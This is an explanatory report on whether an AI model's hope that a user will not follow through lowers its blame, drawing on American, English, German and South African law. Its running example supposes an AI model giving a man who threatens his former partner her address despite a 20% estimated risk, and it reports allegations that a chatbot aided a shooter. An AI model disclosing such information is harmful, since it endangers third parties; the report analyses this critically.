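# Whether an AI Assistant's Hope That a User Will Not Act Reduces Its Blame

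## The question and the terms of blame it uses

AI assistants answer questions from people whose plans they cannot check, and some of those answers would help a person who means to do harm. Culpability is how much blame an agent deserves for an act, given its state of mind. Lawyers and philosophers usually grade it by what the agent wanted, foresaw and ought to have foreseen. Hope does not fit easily into that grading. An assistant may see a real chance that a user will hurt someone, help the user anyway, and hope that the user will not do it. The question is whether that hope lowers the assistant's culpability, and how the assistant's own estimate of the chance should affect its blame.

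This report uses one example throughout. A man tells an AI assistant that his former partner "will pay" and asks for her new address. The assistant estimates a 20% chance that he will go there and hurt her. It hopes he will calm down, and it gives him the address. If he does go and hurt her, that is follow-through, which means that the user actually does the harmful thing the information would help with. The example leaves open whether he goes, because what he does later can't change the assistant's state of mind when it answered.

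### Judging the assistant as a person in its place

The working assumption is that the assistant deserves the same blame as a person in its place would, such as a clerk at an enquiry desk who has read the same messages, made the same estimate and formed the same wish. This leaves open whether a language model has wishes or beliefs. Legal scholars already use a similar device. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, uses "AI-crime" for an act by an algorithm that would be a crime if a human performed it with the necessary state of mind.

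Prosecutors in Florida have reasoned in the same way. In April 2026 the state's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University in which two people died. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder", he said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). Prosecutors say that the chatbot told the accused gunman when the student union was busiest. No court has yet found this allegation proven, according to Infobae's *Florida impulsa sanciones penales contra empresas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). OpenAI answered that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime", as quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

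Uthmeier's comparison concerns the conduct and does not make the chatbot a possible defendant. He conceded this himself, adding that ChatGPT "is not a person", according to Newsday. When he proposed criminal penalties for AI companies in September 2026, he asked how aware the corporate executives had been, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). The executives' awareness is what would count in such a prosecution.

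Legal liability concerns whom a court may punish or order to pay, while moral blame concerns who deserves reproach and how much. Even a human being can be subject to one without the other. Under American law, a person who aids a crime is generally liable only if she acted with the purpose of seeing it succeed, and knowledge combined with indifference is usually too little, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*. By that standard, the clerk who gave out the address on a 20% estimate, hoping for the best, would probably not be convicted as an accomplice to the assault, but she could still have done wrong. Conversely, a court can fine a person for some minor offences even if she was not at fault. This report is about moral blame, and it uses criminal law's terms for states of mind because they are more exact than everyday ones.

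### The four levels of fault

The most influential version of that vocabulary is in section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for legislatures that the American Law Institute, an association of judges, practising lawyers and academics, adopted in 1962. The Code is not itself law, but by the Institute's own count it had influenced thirty-four new state codes by 1983. Its drafters wanted legislatures to replace words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, with four terms. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that these run from most to least culpable. The definitions vary slightly depending on whether they concern the nature of an act, its circumstances or its result. The definitions for results apply here because injury to the former partner would be a result.

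A person acts with purpose when it is his "conscious object" to cause the result. The assistant in the running case would act with purpose if it took the man's side and gave him the address so that he would hurt her, even though he is unlikely to do so. In an example Ashton takes from Alexander and Kessler, an assassin fires from so far away that he will probably miss. If the shot does kill, he has still killed intentionally.

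Knowledge requires awareness that the result is "practically certain". For the assistant to have that awareness, the man would have to write something like, "I'm standing in her street with a loaded gun and only need the house number." The assistant does not want her to be hurt, but it puts the chance that she will be at 99% and gives him the number.

Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The running case as it stands is the natural example, because the assistant answers despite seeing a one-in-five chance of harm, though it neither aims at the harm nor thinks it nearly certain.

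In the negligent version, the assistant takes "will pay" to mean that the woman owes him rent, and violence does not occur to it. A reasonable person who read those words next to a request for a new address would have thought of violence, and the assistant is at fault for not doing so.

Two further rules in the section make the boundary between recklessness and negligence important. Proof of a higher level of fault always satisfies a requirement for a lower one. Where a statute names no level of fault, the American Law Institute makes recklessness sufficient, so negligence counts only if the legislature has said so. An agent who saw the risk, as the assistant in the running case did, can therefore be convicted of many offences that an agent who overlooked it did not commit.

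The word "hopes" occurs once in section 2.02, where it counts against the defendant. A person acts purposely as to a circumstance if he is aware of it or "believes or hopes" that it exists. A buyer who hopes that the goods are stolen therefore acts purposely as to that circumstance, just as a buyer who knows they are stolen does. None of the four definitions mentions a hope that harm will not occur.

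### What recklessness requires

The Code's definition of recklessness has five parts: the person is aware of a risk, the risk is substantial, it is unjustifiable, the person disregards it, and doing so grossly deviates from how a law-abiding person would behave.

Awareness is a fact about the agent's mind. The Code conveys it with the word "consciously", and New York's statute, which FindLaw reproduces, requires that the person be "aware of" the risk as well as consciously disregard it. An agent who puts the chance of harm at 20% thinks that the harm will probably not happen but is still aware of the risk. With human defendants, awareness is often the hardest part to establish. Ashton recalls an English trial judge who reminded a jury that it could not take the top off a man's head and look inside. Ashton expects algorithms to be easier because an investigator can examine their workings,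 though he concedes that some never predict the results of their actions. A language model may write its estimate into its reasoning trace, the text that it writes before it answers, but how far such text reveals a state of mind is disputed. Rapp (2008), in *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, argues from behavioural economics that people's decisions often do not fall neatly into conscious and unconscious ones. His subject is the law of civil wrongs, but the doubt would apply to criminal law too. The running case avoids the difficulty by stipulating that the assistant has a definite figure in mind.

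No fixed probability makes a risk substantial, because, as Ashton explains, the severity of the harm also matters. A one in two hundred chance of a death is more serious than the same chance of a broken window. He adds that automation can turn a small risk per answer into a large total risk, which the comparison with a single clerk tends to hide. If each of a thousand answers carries an independent 0.5% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harm is above 99%. The running case involves a risk of serious injury to a person, and at 20% that risk would be difficult to call insubstantial on any view.

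Whether a risk is unjustifiable depends on the agent's reason for taking it. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, written for a state code modelled on section 2.02, reproduces an example from the Model Penal Code's own drafters. A surgeon who performs an operation that he knows is very likely to kill the patient is not reckless if he reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. The same reasoning can be applied to disclosing the address. Suppose that the former partner had collapsed at home and the assistant read her address out to an ambulance crew while the man was listening. The chance of later violence might again be 20%, but the disclosure would be easy to defend. In the running case, the man's only stated reason for wanting the address is that she will pay.

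*Crime and Culpability* (2009) goes further and argues that whether a risk is substantial depends partly on whether taking it is justified. If that is right, it makes little sense to ask whether a 20% risk is "substantial" before asking what the assistant could achieve by answering. Taking a much smaller risk might be reckless if answering had no benefit.

Conscious disregard, as used here, is the act of going ahead despite being aware of a risk, and the assistant did this when it gave the address. In ordinary speech, "disregard" can also suggest a failure to care. Someone defending the assistant would probably start with that meaning, since an agent that hopes for a good outcome does in some sense care about it.

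The last part, gross deviation, requires that going ahead be a gross departure from what a law-abiding person would have done "in the actor's situation". The drafters acknowledged that this is a value judgement no formula can replace, and that the jury must decide whether the conduct deserves condemnation. The phrase "in the actor's situation" leaves a little room for individual circumstances. According to the Hawaii State Legislature, a court would take into account that the defendant was blind or had received a blow to the head, but not his heredity, intelligence or temperament. No court has decided how this applies to an AI assistant, but it suggests that the assistant's inability to see the man or ring the police would count as part of its situation, while a trained eagerness to please would count as temperament and would not excuse it. Ashton raises the possibility that the right comparison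 is with a "reasonable algorithm" rather than a person, but under the working assumption the comparison here is with a person.

Awareness and disregard therefore concern the agent's state of mind. Other people judge whether the risk was substantial, whether anything justified it and how far the conduct fell below the standard. The Code requires them to judge by the circumstances the agent knew, not with hindsight. If the man had a conviction for assault that the assistant could not have discovered, the conviction could not make the assistant's choice more reckless. Negligence uses much the same three tests but does not require the agent to have been aware of the risk.

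In England, e-lawresources' *R v G & R [2003] 3 WLR House of Lords* reports, the House of Lords quashed the convictions of boys who had lit newspapers under a bin, assuming the fire would burn out. The court held in *R v G* (2003) that a person is reckless as to a result if he sees a risk of it and taking that risk is unreasonable given what he knows. According to the summary in the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, the Lords reasoned that it was neither moral nor just to convict a defendant who had foreseen nothing because someone else would have foreseen the result. Australian federal law is similar in structure but keeps the word "substantial", according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix*. Under all of these definitions, the assistant is in a different position from boys who saw no danger.

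### What "I hope he won't" can mean

Philosophers commonly analyse hope as a desire for an outcome together with a belief that the outcome is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) calls this the standard account and notes that many philosophers take hope to be independent of how probable the outcome seems. A patient can hope for a miraculous cure without expecting one. In what follows, "hope" without a qualifier means wanting an outcome while regarding it as possible but not certain. But people use the word more loosely, and "I hope he won't" can mean at least four things.

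The assistant's hope may express only a wish that the man stay at home. Such a wish is compatible with any estimate of the harm's likelihood short of certainty, so it is not evidence of how likely the harm is. It does show that the assistant was not aiming at the harm, which rules out purpose. The central dispute is whether it does anything more.

Sometimes the speaker means that she trusts him not to do it, and such trust can be well founded or not. Suppose the man had written in similar terms last month, had then talked the matter over with his brother, and was now asking for the address because he and his former partner had agreed that he would post her belongings. An assistant that relied on those facts would have well-founded trust, which is a confident expectation, supported by facts, that the harm will not happen. Legal systems that recognise *dolus eventualis*, a form of intent in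 which the agent foresees a possible harm and accepts it, give considerable weight to the difference between such trust and a bare hope.

The sentence can also express a belief that the man won't act, with "I hope" added mostly out of politeness. An assistant that really believes he is harmless may not be aware of any risk, and recklessness requires awareness. The American Law Institute treats a mistake of fact as a defence to the extent that it negates the level of fault an offence requires. The assistant may still be negligent if a reasonable person would not have made the mistake. Its blame then depends heavily on how it came by the belief, and in particular on whether it believed him harmless because it wanted him to be.

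Finally, "I hope he won't" may mean that he probably will not. This is true in the running case, where the assistant thinks it 80% likely that he will do nothing. But that is the same estimate as a 20% chance that he will act, so it cannot be a reason to ignore that risk. If the estimate affects blame, it does so through its size and how carefully the assistant made it.

A wish, an estimate, trust and belief each affect blame differently, so an argument that switches from one to another will go wrong. The assistant in the running case has a wish and an estimate. It knows nothing about the man that would support trust, and it cannot believe he is harmless while it estimates a one-in-five chance that he is not.

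## Why not wanting the harm leaves recklessness in place

Anyone who hopes that the man will stay at home thinks that he might not. A defender who points to the assistant's hope therefore concedes that the assistant was aware of a risk, which is the first thing an accuser would have to prove. Philosophers disagree about what hoping is, but not in a way that helps the assistant.

### What hoping involves

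On the standard account, to hope for an outcome is to want it and believe it possible. The account has two versions. R. S. Downie, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, held in 1963 that the hoped-for outcome may be improbable but can't be certain. J. P. Day's 1969 formula requires only that the person think the outcome has some probability, however small. Read literally, it would allow someone to hope for what she is sure of. Downie's version fits ordinary speech better. If a woman knows that her former partner is in a prison two hundred miles away, we would say she is glad, not that she hopes, that he will keep away from her house tonight.

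The assistant hopes that the man will not hurt his former partner. Someone who hopes for an outcome regards it as possible but, under Downie's upper limit, not certain. The assistant therefore regards it as possible that he will hurt her. If it gives the outcome it hopes for a probability *p* between 0 and 1, exclusive, then the probability that he will hurt her is 1 − *p*, which is also above 0 and below 1. An assistant that hopes in this sense cannot claim that it was unaware of the danger.

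Chignell reports a near-consensus among philosophers that the standard account of hope is now inadequate. Ariel Meirav objects that two people can have the same desire and the same estimate of the odds while one hopes and the other despairs. Philip Pettit and Cheshire Calhoun object that the account leaves out whatever makes some hopes keep people going against long odds. These objections are reasons to think that desire and belief are not enough for hope. But the argument about the assistant depends only on the claim that a person who hopes regards the outcome as uncertain, which is compatible with both objections. Even philosophers who treat hope as a basic state of mind, not made out of desire and belief, can accept that claim.

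An assistant's hope that a user will not act shows only that it saw some possibility of harm, while recklessness under the Model Penal Code requires awareness of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. People can hope for something they think almost certain. A passenger may hope that her plane will land safely while putting the chance of a crash at one in several million, and a clerk giving directions to the station may briefly hope that the stranger asking isn't on his way to rob someone. Neither is reckless. In the running case, the assistant's 20% estimate shows the required awareness. Without that estimate, we could not say whether it had been reckless.

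### *Matheson v. Pearson*

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of the American law of civil wrongs that courts often follow, covers reckless conduct in section 500. Under comment f to that section, an actor can be reckless "even though he hopes or even expects that his conduct will prove harmless". The Supreme Court of Utah applied the comment to a school prank in *Matheson v. Pearson* (1980).

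In January 1976 Gaylen Matheson, a maintenance man at a junior high school in Cedar City, was unloading supplies from a pickup truck. Scott Sullivan dared Mike Pearson to throw a tootsie pop (a hard sweet on a stick) at Matheson from a second-floor window. Pearson threw it and hit Matheson on the head, and Matheson fell to his knees. Matheson alleged that he later became dizzy and lost consciousness, and that his health suffered seriously. Pearson and Sullivan testified that they had meant to hit him but not to harm him.

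Matheson sued for negligence more than two years afterwards. The defendants argued that the throw was a more serious wrong, intentional assault and battery, because a suit for that had to begin within one year. The trial court agreed and ended the case without a trial. The state's Supreme Court reversed. It held that a person who throws something commits an intentional wrong only if he intends harm or is substantially certain that harm will result. A jury could find that neither was true of these defendants and that they had acted in reckless disregard of Matheson's safety. The court classed such recklessness as a form of negligence, which had a four-year limit, and left the question of whether the defendants had been reckless for trial.

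The same comment separates recklessness from intent by distinguishing a strong probability of harm from substantial certainty of it. The defendants' wish not to injure Matheson therefore rebutted the allegation of intent, which they themselves were making, but did not rebut recklessness.

The case is good authority for the view that hope is no defence to recklessness, but two differences limit its bearing on the assistant. Civil recklessness under comment f extends to someone who ought to have realised the danger from facts he knew, whereas the Model Penal Code would treat that person as merely negligent. Comment f also requires a "strong probability" of harm, and a 20% chance may not be enough, so the case is poor authority for the view that it is. The words "or even expects" are perhaps more useful than "hopes", because the assistant expects the man to stay at home, which it thinks 80%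 likely. Under comment f, that expectation would not clear it either.

### What hope does remove

The hope rules out purpose, at least in the running case, because the assistant wants the harm not to happen. The Model Penal Code uses the word "hopes" only to widen purpose, and it refers to a different hope, that an incriminating fact is true.

Henderson and Twerski (2001), in *Intent and Recklessness in Tort*, argue that a person intends a consequence in exactly two cases: when she desires it, and when she acts believing that it is certain to follow. Hoping that the harm won't happen excludes the desire but doesn't change the belief, so a person who deeply regrets a side effect still intends it if she is sure that it will come. They add that in a sense she does want it, because she would rather cause it than not act.

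Crump's *What Does Intent Mean?* reproduces the third *Restatement*'s illustrations of both kinds of intent. Wendy throws a rock at Andrew from a hundred feet away. Like the assassin who fires from far away, she will probably miss, but she wants to hit him, and if she does, she has harmed him intentionally. The Jones Company runs an aluminium smelter and knows that the particles it emits will damage neighbouring land. It regrets the damage but has still caused it intentionally. Steve, a police officer in a high-speed chase, knows that someone may well get hurt. He doesn't want that and isn't certain it will happen, so when the fleeing car hits another driver's car, he has not harmed that driver intentionally. The assistant's state of mind resembles Steve's, although Steve has a much better reason for taking the risk.

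Imagine three assistants that receive the same message, estimate the same 20% and give the same address. One wants the woman hurt, another doesn't care what happens to her, and the third hopes the man will calm down. The assistant that wants her hurt acts with purpose, as Wendy does. Crump imagines a killer who says he knew his act would cause a death but didn't care whether the man died. Under the Code's wording, this killer lacks purpose because he had no conscious desire for the death, and his crime falls under knowledge instead. The indifferent assistant lacks purpose for the same reason, but an estimate of 20% is too low to count as knowledge. It is therefore reckless, and so is the hopeful assistant.

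These definitions distinguish only between wanting the harm and not wanting it. Many people would probably also distinguish between being indifferent to whether a woman gets hurt and hoping that she won't, because indifference seems worse.

### Robbers who hope not to shoot

Hope does not always exclude intent, even where the agent is far from certain of the harm. In *R v Jogee* (2016) the UK Supreme Court considered what a helper must have in mind to share a killer's guilt for murder. Jogee had stood outside a house, striking a car with a bottle and shouting encouragement, while his companion Hirsi confronted a man named Fyfe in the hallway and stabbed him to death. The trial judge gave the jury the orthodox direction at the time, that Jogee was guilty of murder if he took part and realised that Hirsi might use the knife with intent to cause really serious harm. The Supreme Court held that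 this rule was mistaken because it treated foresight as intent to assist. Foresight is evidence of that intent, sometimes strong evidence, but the jury must decide whether to infer it.

The court also guarded against the opposite mistake by recognising that people can intend what they would prefer to avoid. In its example, a gang goes armed to rob a bank, no doubt hoping not to need the guns. A jury may still find that they all intended to use the guns if they met resistance, with intent to cause at least grievous bodily harm. This is conditional intent, a settled intention to do something if a certain condition arises. The robbers hope that nobody will resist, but that hope does not change their decision about what to do if somebody does. Crump reports that the United States Supreme Court also accepted a conditional state of mind as intent in *Holloway v. United States*, though he thinks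 the decision diluted the standard.

The assistant in the running case has no such plan. It has not decided that the woman should be hurt if she refuses to pay, or under any other condition. It supplies an address and leaves the rest to the man. But a small change would bring it close to the robbers. Suppose he asks how to get in if she won't open the door, and the assistant tells him how to force the lock, hoping that she will open it. The assistant has then provided help for the case in which she resists, while hoping, as the robbers do, that she won't.

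In another of the court's examples, a supplier gives a weapon to someone who has no lawful purpose for having it. The supplier intends to provide the means of committing a crime but does not care what the recipient does, or whether he uses the weapon at all. The court offered this as a possible case of intent to assist. An address is different because people often have lawful reasons for wanting one, and the assistant thinks the man will probably not use it to commit violence. If he had made plain that he wanted the address only to attack her, the assistant could hardly say that it had meant to help him with something else.

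Jogee's counsel argued that without intent he was guilty of neither murder nor manslaughter. The court called this hopeless. He had at least joined a violent venture that carried an obvious risk of some harm and ended in a death, and manslaughter on that basis requires no intent to kill or seriously injure anyone. English manslaughter of this kind uses an objective test, so it isn't recklessness in the sense used here. But as in *Matheson*, the absence of intent changes which wrong the defendant may have committed, and he remains answerable for the danger.

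### Choice or indifference

Legal philosophers disagree about whether recklessness should depend on attitude. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff describes a view he calls orthodox subjectivism, on which it should not. On this view, the law should judge people by what they choose, whatever they feel about it, and a reckless person chooses to take an unreasonable risk. A man who sets fire to a hotel is therefore reckless if he knows that he is endangering the guests, even if he feels bad about them and hopes that none of them gets hurt. If he doesn't know, he isn't reckless, however little he cares about them.

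Alexander and Ferzan defend a similar view in *Crime and Culpability*, where an act's culpability depends on the risks the agent believes it is imposing on others and its reasons for imposing them. A hope is neither a belief about risk nor a reason for imposing it. The assistant presumably gave the address because the man asked for it and it wanted to be useful, not because it hoped he would stay at home. If the indifferent assistant believed the risk was the same and answered for the same reason, the two are equally culpable. The assistant that wanted the woman hurt is more culpable because her injury was its reason for answering.

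Duff thinks this leaves out something important. He imagines a bridegroom who misses his wedding because he is in the pub with friends and forgets about it. The bride would not accept this as mere forgetfulness, since a man who cared for her at all could not have forgotten. Duff says the same about Miller, a real robber who killed his victim by hitting him hard on the head with a piece of wood. If Miller never noticed that the blow might be fatal, that failure was itself a sign of how little the victim's life mattered to him. Duff therefore defines recklessness by practical indifference, an attitude that people show in what they do and in what they fail to notice.

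Hoping that no harm will follow mostly doesn't help an agent under Duff's theory of indifference, because the indifference he means is not a feeling, and a warm feeling cannot disprove it. In his example, two drivers each speed towards a pedestrian, see that they might kill him and hope that he will get out of the way. The first is in a hurry, and the second wants to frighten him by putting his life in danger. Both drivers are reckless despite their hope. If both kill him, Duff would convict the second driver of murder, because endangering his life was part of what she was trying to do, and would treat the first as guilty of a lesser offence. By the same reasoning, an assistant that gave out the address so that the woman would live in fear would be worse than the one in the running case, even if it sincerely hoped that the man would never touch her.

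Another of Duff's examples could help a defender more. A man repairing a roof throws debris to the ground, realising that someone might be passing but thinking it unlikely, and he injures a passer-by. Duff thinks it harsh to convict him of the same offence as someone who thought injury probable, because his conduct is closer to negligence. The defender might say that looking up an address is also innocent in itself, and that the assistant also thought harm was unlikely. But Duff makes this concession for acts that are dangerous only because of some circumstance outside what the agent intends to do. The user's words about his former partner are part of the request that the assistant is answering, so it is doubtful that the concession applies. The concession also does not depend on hope, since a roofer who hoped that nobody would be hit would have no better claim to leniency than one who had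 no such hope.

Both theories thus reach the same result when the hope makes no difference to what the agent does. The hopeful assistant may still have the better character, since it would be sorry afterwards and might be easier to persuade to refuse next time. But it was free to withhold the address, and it preferred to answer despite a one-in-five chance that she would be hurt, so its hope, however sincere, was weaker than its wish to be useful.

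### Whether hope lowers the degree of blame

Some laws grade recklessness by attitude. Duff notes that under the Model Penal Code a reckless killing is murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". New York's law refers to "depraved indifference", and the state's highest court has decided two cases that resemble the running case in an important way. In both, a mother left a child exposed to another person's violence or its effects but did not want the child to die.

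In *People v. Lewie* (2011), a mother repeatedly left her eight-month-old son with a boyfriend she knew to be violent, and he eventually inflicted a fatal brain injury. The court upheld her conviction for second-degree manslaughter. According to Justia's summary, *The People v. Lewie*, she knew of the substantial and unjustifiable risk that he would fatally injure her son, and the jury was entitled to find that she consciously disregarded it. But the court vacated her conviction for first-degree reckless endangerment, which required depraved indifference, because the evidence showed that she "feared the worst and…hoped for the best", in the court's words (quoted in Law and Religion Forum's *The Look of Depraved Heart Murder*, 2013). Her hope that the harm would not happen therefore ruled out depraved indifference but not recklessness.

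In *People v Matos* (New York Court of Appeals, 2012), a mother came home to find that her partner had severely beaten her 23-month-old son. She helped to splint his broken leg with slats from a crib, gave him children's ibuprofen and put him to bed. She did not call for help for about seven hours, and he died. A jury convicted her of depraved indifference murder of a child. The court's majority set the verdict aside because the prosecution had not proved that she was completely indifferent. It found her efforts "woefully inadequate" but thought they showed some concern. Two judges dissented because they thought the jury could reasonably have concluded that she used the splint and the medicine to avoid a hospital, where questions might have implicated her.

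New York has taken both sides of the philosophers' dispute. Until 2006, the court treated depraved indifference as a description of the factual setting, so a defendant's feelings about the risk did not matter. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove it as a state of mind. The majority in *Matos* admitted that the mother's conduct might have fallen under the murder provision as the legislature enacted it in 1990, and it invited the legislature to consider amending the statute.

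The New York approach distinguishes the indifferent assistant from the hopeful one. If the risk were grave enough, a court could treat the indifferent assistant as worse, even though both were reckless. A legal system without a special category for indifference could draw a similar distinction at sentencing. Duff observes that English law already leaves the difference between intentional and reckless wounding to sentencing.

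For moral blame this seems right, within limits. The mother in *Lewie* got no reduction for leaving her son with a man she feared, but her hope did defeat the further accusation that his life meant nothing to her. Similarly, the hopeful assistant avoids the additional blame that the indifferent one deserves for not caring, but its hope doesn't reduce the blame it deserves for giving a possibly violent man the address for no good reason.

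### Precautions

A hope that leads the agent to do something about the risk is different from hope alone. Pettit suggests that hoping, in its stronger form, means acting as if the desired outcome will happen or has a good chance of happening, while taking precautions means acting as if the feared outcome will happen. An assistant that hoped in Pettit's sense would hand over the address as if the man were going to calm down, which is very nearly disregarding the risk. Adrienne Martin objects that hopeful people don't usually pretend the odds are better than they are, but regard the actual odds as good enough to try. Her account doesn't help the assistant either, because the assistant would be deciding that 80% odds are good enough when the person who might get hurt is someone else.

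Duff discusses an English case that shows how to count a precaution. Mr Shimmen, an expert in a Korean martial art, was showing off to friends by aiming a kick close to a shop window. To be safe, he aimed to miss by two inches instead of his usual two millimetres, but he broke the window. He said that he had eliminated as much risk as possible. Duff argues that we should consider how risky Shimmen believed the kick he aimed was, not the closer kick he had decided against. He adds that a person who has eliminated as much risk as possible still believes that some is left, and that impressing friends is not a good enough reason to take even a slight risk with someone else's window. Shimmen was therefore reckless despite his precaution.

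The same test applies to an assistant. Suppose it gives the man the address, warns him that turning up uninvited could get him arrested, and thinks the warning lowers the chance of violence from 20% to 18%. It should be judged for taking an 18% risk, which is hardly better than 20%. Suppose instead that it withholds the address, explains how he can send a letter or a claim for money through a solicitor, and thinks this lowers the chance to 1%. He can still pursue any lawful claim he has, so the assistant has a respectable reason for taking a much smaller risk, and it may not be reckless at all. If it gives the address and adds only "I hope you'll stay calm", expecting the words to have no effect, the risk is still 20%. A badly chosen warning could even increase the danger, for instance by telling him that she moved because she was afraid of him.

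Duff's theory and that of Alexander and Ferzan could give different results when an agent takes a precaution that he knows is almost useless. If only the believed risk and the agent's reasons count, an empty warning does not reduce blame. If attitude also counts, the warning may be evidence that the agent cared a little, as the splint and the ibuprofen were for the majority in *Matos*. The dissent in that case is a reason for caution, because people also take weak precautions to protect themselves. An assistant might add a stock warning only so that nobody could complain about the answer, in which case the warning would show no concern for the woman. Asking the man why he wanted the address would have been better evidence of concern, because it would have taken only one sentence and his reply might have changed the assistant's estimate of the risk.

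## Bare hope and well-founded trust in German and South African law

Under the Model Penal Code, someone who sees a substantial risk and takes it without good reason is reckless, whether he trusted that nothing would happen or only hoped so. German and South African criminal law has no such category between intent and negligence. When a person foresees a death and goes on to cause it, the courts look to his attitude to decide which of the two applies. He acted with *dolus eventualis*, and may be guilty of murder, if he accepted the death, but he showed only conscious negligence if he trusted that it would not happen.

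"I hope he won't" can therefore help the assistant's defense more under German or South African law than in an American state, provided the words express trust. If they express only a wish, the assistant may be worse off under German or South African law, because the alternative to negligence there is intent.

### The German formula and the dispute behind it

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof, restated its long-standing formula in BGH (2018), the first of two rulings on a fatal street race in Berlin. A person kills with *dolus eventualis* if he recognises death as a possible and not wholly remote consequence of his act, and either approves of it or at least resigns himself to it for the sake of his goal, even if the death is unwelcome to him. He is consciously negligent if he sees death as possible but does not agree to it, and trusts seriously, not just vaguely, that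 it will not happen.

Someone who hopes to avoid a bad outcome doesn't want it, but under this formula he may still have resigned himself to it, because people can put up with things they don't want. The formula also leaves a gap for an anxious driver who drives on hoping not to kill anyone, but who has neither accepted that he might nor trusts that he won't. The word "resigns" probably covers him, since he goes ahead for the sake of his goal with no grounds for trusting that he will avoid a death, but a court would still have to find on the evidence that he had resigned himself.

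German scholars have long disagreed about whether this kind of intent lies in what the agent knew or in what he willed. On the simplest knowledge-based theory, anyone who regards a harm as a real possibility and goes ahead intends it. Trust matters here only when it removes the belief in danger, as when a driver becomes so sure of getting through that he no longer thinks a crash is possible. A more demanding version requires the agent to think the harm probable. Hope would make no difference under either version. The assistant in the running case, with its estimate of 20%, would have intent under the simplest version and probably not under the more demanding one.

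Theories based on will require something beyond knowledge that harm is possible, such as approval of the harm, resignation to it or indifference to whether it happens. Their supporters can point out that if such knowledge were enough, almost nothing would count as conscious negligence. A driver who overtakes on a bend, thinks "this could go wrong" and kills someone would then be a murderer. Opponents can reply that nobody can observe approval or resignation, and that people have little control over how they feel about a risk, even though they choose whether to take it.

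South African lawyers face the same choice. *Death on the roads and dolus eventualis*, a comment on the level-crossing case described below, quotes J. M. Burchell's textbook definition, which requires only that the agent foresee the possible consequence and proceed. It has no separate element of acceptance.

The BGH requires both knowledge and will. It treats the danger of the act as an important indicator of each, but neither danger nor probability is decisive alone. The trial court must consider all the circumstances, including the defendant's personality, state of mind at the time and motives.

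### The race on the Kurfürstendamm

At about half past midnight on 1 February 2016, two drivers, whom the judgments call H and N, stopped side by side at a red light on the Kurfürstendamm, a main street in Berlin. They raced to the next red light, then raced again, and N, in the more powerful car, won both times. They then began a longer race of about 1.6 kilometres. As H came out of a bend behind N, he saw a red light at a junction about 250 metres ahead. Buildings blocked his view into the side street. He could still have braked, but he pressed the accelerator to the floor and entered the junction at 160 to 170 km/h, where the limit was 50. He hit a car coming out of the side street on a green light, and its driver died at the scene.

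The Berlin Regional Court convicted both men of murder in 2017 and sentenced them to life imprisonment. The BGH set the verdict aside a year later, partly because the trial judges had placed the men's intent too late. The judges had found that the men accepted a possible death "at the latest" when they entered the junction, but also that by then they could no longer avoid the collision. Intent must exist when the person does what causes the death, or while he can still prevent it. By the same rule, an assistant would not have accepted the harm when it answered if it took "will pay" to refer to rent, sent the address, and understood the threat only from the man's next message.

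The trial judges had also mishandled the danger to the drivers themselves. The BGH held that a person who endangers himself can still intend to kill, but that when a driver takes a risk without setting out to hurt anyone, his awareness of danger to himself can suggest that he trusted in a good outcome. A court must therefore ask how much danger he thought he was in, which may depend on whether he was in a car or on a motorcycle, and whether he risked hitting a cyclist or a lorry.

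The Berlin judges had avoided that inquiry by reasoning that drivers of such cars feel as safe as in a tank or a castle. The BGH replied that no such rule of experience exists. The judges had also contradicted themselves, since they thought the drivers saw no danger to themselves but accepted that N's passenger, sitting beside him, might suffer fatal injuries.

On the same day the court decided the case of a motorcyclist in Bremen who had killed a pedestrian. It rejected appeals by both the prosecution and the defendant, leaving his conviction for negligent killing in place (BGH, *Fahrlässige Tötung im Straßenverkehr*, 2018). According to the decision's published headings, the rider's awareness of the danger to himself was again a sign to weigh in distinguishing intent from conscious negligence.

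A different panel of Berlin judges retried H and N and again convicted both of murder. In the second appeal, *Zur Bedeutung der Eigengefährdung für das Vorliegen von bedingtem Tötungsvorsatz* (2020), the BGH upheld H's murder conviction but not N's. The trial judges had treated N as a joint killer without showing that the men had decided together to kill. An agreement to race does not establish such a decision, even if both racers know that someone may die.

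The new trial judges found that H had pictured the front of his car hitting the weaker side of a crossing car, and had expected to come away with light injuries. He wasn't wearing a seat belt, but he never did, and he felt very safe in a modern car. The BGH accepted these findings and added that a driver can accept one kind of accident while trusting that another, more dangerous to him, won't happen. If the accident he accepted is the one that occurs, his confidence that he wouldn't hit a lorry is irrelevant.

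H's lawyers had argued that he could not have accepted a crash for the sake of winning, because a crash would lose him the race. This is a good argument, and an agent that wants its help to be useful could make a similar one. But the BGH saw no contradiction between wanting to win and accepting the risk of a crash. H hoped to win in front of acquaintances who were waiting beyond the junction. He recognised that a serious accident might cost him the race, yet he raised the risk to the limit for the chance of winning. A gambler similarly accepts that he may lose his stake, even though he very much wants to keep it.

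H told a traffic psychologist that he had superior driving skills, could see for kilometres ahead at night and felt that he could always stop or swerve. The trial judges gave this no weight because it did not amount to a serious mental disorder. The BGH found that reasoning legally doubtful, since a mental state short of illness can be relevant to whether a person accepted a result. But it let the verdict stand because H knew that at that speed he could no longer react to crossing traffic. He had knowingly given up control, so he had no basis for trusting that some manoeuvre would prevent a collision.

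H then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which declined in BVerfG (2022) to take up the case. It considered the BGH's distinction between *dolus eventualis* and conscious negligence settled enough to satisfy the constitution, though it acknowledged that scholars criticize the distinction and that it is somewhat unclear in borderline cases. It also did not object to using the danger of the act as evidence both that H knew of the risk and that he accepted it. This practice brings the courts close to a knowledge theory. If an act is dangerous enough, the same facts prove both knowledge and acceptance, unless the judges find reason to think the agent trusted that the harm would not occur.

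### *S v Humphreys*

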